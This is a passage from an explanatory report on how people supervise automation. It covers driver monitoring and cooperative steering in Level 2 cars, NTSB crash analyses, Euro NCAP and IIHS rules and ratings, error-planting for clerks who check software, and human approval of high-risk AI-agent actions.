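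The owners watched videos of motorway driving in a car of the make they owned. In one, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In another, the pickup had been weaving. Owners with cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48 percent less likely beside the weaving one. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands off the wheel.

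These are intentions, not observed driving, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways. Hands-free driving doesn't easily explain the result, because each group included one make that offered it and one that didn't. IIHS suggests that people hesitate to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time.

Most owners believed their system kept helping them steer after they gently adjusted the wheel, even if it didn't. A Tesla or GM owner who believes this could let go of the wheel after a small correction and drift out of the lane. Cooperative steering would remove one cause of mode confusion by making the belief true.

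The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which cooperative steering systems that yielded more easily to the driver kept less exactly to the centre of the lane. Drivers could feel the car wandering, which discouraged them from relying on it too much. This only helps people who are holding the wheel. The Ford in San Antonio had cooperative steering, but its driver wasn't touching the wheel just before the crash.

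### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person at a desk can stay involved by working out an answer before looking at the program's. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some people opened the readings they needed to check the advice and still followed it when it was wrong. Someone who has already committed to an answer at least has to notice if the program's is different.

The drawback is that the person does the whole job. Suppose the clerk gets 2 percent of claims wrong, the program gets 5 percent wrong, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 claims, they disagree on about 68, and each disagreement takes another ten minutes to settle. They are both wrong on about one of the 1,000. The total is about 10,900 minutes, compared with 14,000 for the clerk alone and 7,490 for ordinary checking that catches 70 percent of failures.

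Ordinary checking is therefore better for expense claims. Having the person decide before seeing the program's answer takes less time overall once an uncaught error wastes more than about 430 minutes, so it suits cancer scans better than taxi receipts. Deciding first has less of an advantage if the person and the program tend to make mistakes on the same cases, or if people abandon a correct answer when the program gives a different one.

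An office could also use the method on a random tenth of its claims. This would add about 600 minutes to the time needed to check everything, and it would give the clerk regular manual practice. Comparing the clerk's answers with the program's would show the program's error rate, including errors that an ordinary check misses. Nobody knows whether a tenth is enough to maintain a skill, because the share in the skill formula ranges from 3 to 97 percent depending on its assumptions.

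Scheduled practice makes the most sense for pilots and others who rarely do the task by hand. Most drivers with Level 2 automation still do most of their driving themselves. More steering practice would have done little to help the San Antonio driver, whose problem was where he was looking.

### Letting people experience failures

People may supervise better after seeing a system fail. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, staged a failure for each of 96 drivers. The researchers first told each driver that the car's steering assistance was either more capable or less capable, which was true for some drivers and false for others. The drivers then used it on public roads and a test track, where they sometimes had to text or watch a video. Midway through the track session, the car either left its lane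 or came up behind a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view.

Drivers who had heard that the system was very capable took their hands off the wheel more on public roads, regardless of its actual ability. But neither the description nor the system's actual ability affected how quickly they responded to the surprise. Afterwards, drivers in every group kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more than before, but their ratings of trust did not fall significantly.

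One bad experience changed behaviour more clearly than it changed stated trust. The study doesn't show how long the change lasts, because it followed people only for the rest of the session. It also doesn't show that they would have responded faster to another failure. Some drivers may have learned the wrong lesson, since several never braked for the slow vehicle and left it to the adaptive cruise control.

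An employer can plant false claims in office work, although nobody can safely stage such failures on a motorway. A clerk checking a program that is right 99.8 percent of the time finds an error about once every 33 hours at best. If the employer adds 18 false claims to every 1,000, the clerk encounters an error about every three and a half hours, and checking each 1,000 original claims takes 72 minutes longer. Similarly, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of some passengers' bags.

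The employer also learns how well the clerk checks. If the clerk catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the real detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 61 and 79 percent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove the ones the clerk misses before payments go out.

More frequent errors may not be enough to improve checking. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people whose automation steadily failed seven times in ten minutes still missed most of the failures. Telling the clerk about each missed error may matter more. This is possible with planted errors, since real errors that the clerk misses usually stay hidden.

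### Watching the driver

A car can also check whether the driver is supervising it. Older systems used a sensor that detects small turning forces on the steering wheel. In the Williston crash, the car had detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. A camera gives better evidence of attention because it records where the driver is looking.

The Ford Mach-E monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car shows a message and sounds a chime, though it skips the chime if the driver is already looking at the instrument panel. It then adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually brakes. But looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer.

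A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds at a time, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and never get an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also counts repeated short glances. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) treats a driver as distracted after a total of ten seconds looking away within 30 seconds. According to the NTSB, only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB recovered the San Antonio driver's glances for the last five seconds before the crash, to which both rules can be applied:

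| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Ford's timer | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 |

Ford's timer never exceeded 1.6 seconds. The Euro NCAP count rose by four seconds and never reset, because none of the driver's glances at the road lasted more than 0.4 seconds.

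Whether the count would have reached ten depends on how long he looked away earlier. The car had warned him 29 and eight seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for five or eight seconds. The NTSB adds these glances to the last four seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But most of the first long glance must have come just before that period. Even without that part, the total is ten to 13 seconds, plus any glances the car didn't record.

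He had therefore probably looked away for long enough to trigger a Euro NCAP warning, but nobody knows where he looked in the three seconds after the last alert. If he looked at the road for two of those seconds, the count reset to zero and could have reached only about five by the time of the crash. If he didn't, a warning was likely, but it might have come too late to help.

A driver can get around the Euro NCAP rule too, by keeping each look away under three seconds and looking at the road for two seconds before the total reaches ten. That driver could spend only about a fifth of the time watching the road. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) also lets carmakers declare their own method of counting short glances, including how long a driver must look at the road to reset the count.

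Neither rule works if the car misjudges where the driver is looking, which may have happened in the Philadelphia crash. The driver seemed to be facing the road but was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested this in a similar Ford, the software classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. Euro NCAP now gives points for detecting phones in that position.

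Even a driver who is watching the road may not act. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which drivers could detect a hazard but expected the car to respond to it.

### The cost of more warnings

Stricter monitoring produces more alerts, most of them when nothing bad would have happened. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) found that, in ordinary driving, people crossed Euro NCAP's limit for a single long look away every 1.1 hours and its limit for repeated short glances every 4.8 hours. Someone who drives five hours a week would get four or five warnings a week for long looks and one for short glances. Seeing Machines develops driver-monitoring technology, so it has an interest in showing that the limits are practical.

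Euro NCAP tries to limit how much alerts annoy drivers. Its testers note irrelevant alerts on public roads, and it can withhold points for features drivers would find seriously unacceptable. It also lets carmakers suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged one, as long as the car responds to distraction in other ways. A driver like the one in San Antonio, who had already received several alerts, might then get no more of them that trip.

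One such response is to make the car's emergency systems react sooner, which doesn't depend on persuading the driver to look up. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025), the previous edition of Euro NCAP's protocol, requires the collision warning or emergency braking to activate at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted. At 75 mph, this is a small gain of about seven metres.

### What drivers learn from reminders

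IIHS and MIT gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot then relied only on a steering-wheel sensor to monitor drivers. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In roughly half of these, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

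By the fourth week, drivers were getting 26 percent more initial reminders per 1,000 miles than in the first, but 64 percent fewer of the reminders escalated. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, and they let go again sooner once the alert stopped. They were also looking away, taking both hands off the wheel and doing other things more often during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. A carmaker that counted only escalations could wrongly conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

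The percentages are imprecise because the study had only 14 drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 times that Autopilot locked a driver out. The study also measured attention only around alerts, so we don't know how attentive the drivers were for the rest of the trip. But it does show that a reminder can train people to satisfy the sensor, much as requiring a clerk to open every invoice can train the clerk to click without reading. Cameras make this harder, but drivers can learn to satisfy a camera too, by glancing up every few seconds.

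### Ratings and rules

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* still listed only those 14 in January 2026. These are some of the results:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Cooperative steering | Safety features |
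|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

"Safety features" covers whether the automation works with seat belts undone or emergency braking switched off. The ratings apply to older models, and Tesla's software predated a December 2023 recall. No system did well in every category, but each category had at least one system that did well, so carmakers already know how to build all these safeguards.

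BlueCruise got a good rating for attention reminders, although its timer allowed the pattern of glances in San Antonio. In the test, a driver looks away and keeps looking away, and the car must give both a visible and an audible alert within ten seconds. A car can pass without being able to detect a driver who keeps glancing back and forth.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, during both manual and partly automated driving. In March 2026 the United States had no equivalent requirement, though the NTSB had asked for performance standards in 2020. In April letters, the NTSB (2026) urged the safety regulator NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road. It asked Ford to build the same monitoring into its new cars.

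### When to remove the supervisor

A company can avoid all these problems by building a system that needs no supervisor. IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68 percent lower than those of human drivers. This shows that removing the driver can work for a carefully built service in chosen areas. Level 2 cars from other carmakers are designed to rely on a supervising driver, so the finding doesn't mean their drivers can safely stop watching.

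As with the step from Level 2 to Level 3, if the human supervisor is removed, the software has to make fewer errors just to be as safe as before. The company would need to cut the software's errors by 70 percent if drivers had been catching seven in ten, but by only 10 percent if they had been catching one in ten. Better driver monitoring therefore strengthens the case for keeping a supervisor, while long stretches without a failure weaken it.

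Removing the supervisor makes most sense when the system can detect its own limits and stop safely, or when failures develop too fast for a person to respond. It also makes sense when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with small expense claims once the program is accurate enough. Supervision is better when failures are visible and leave time to act, and when checking the work takes much less effort than doing it. If a failure would be disastrous and neither the system nor a supervisor could catch it in time, people should do the task by hand or change it, for instance by driving more slowly.

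Many jobs can be split into actions that an AI agent takes unsupervised and actions that need a person's approval. An agent might take 1,000 actions in a day, of which ten delete records or send money. It could wait for approval before each of those ten and do the other 990 unsupervised, provided that someone can undo them. A reviewer can give each request far more attention when there are ten than when there are 1,000, and the software can recognise a deletion command even if the agent is wrong about whether the deletion is a good idea.
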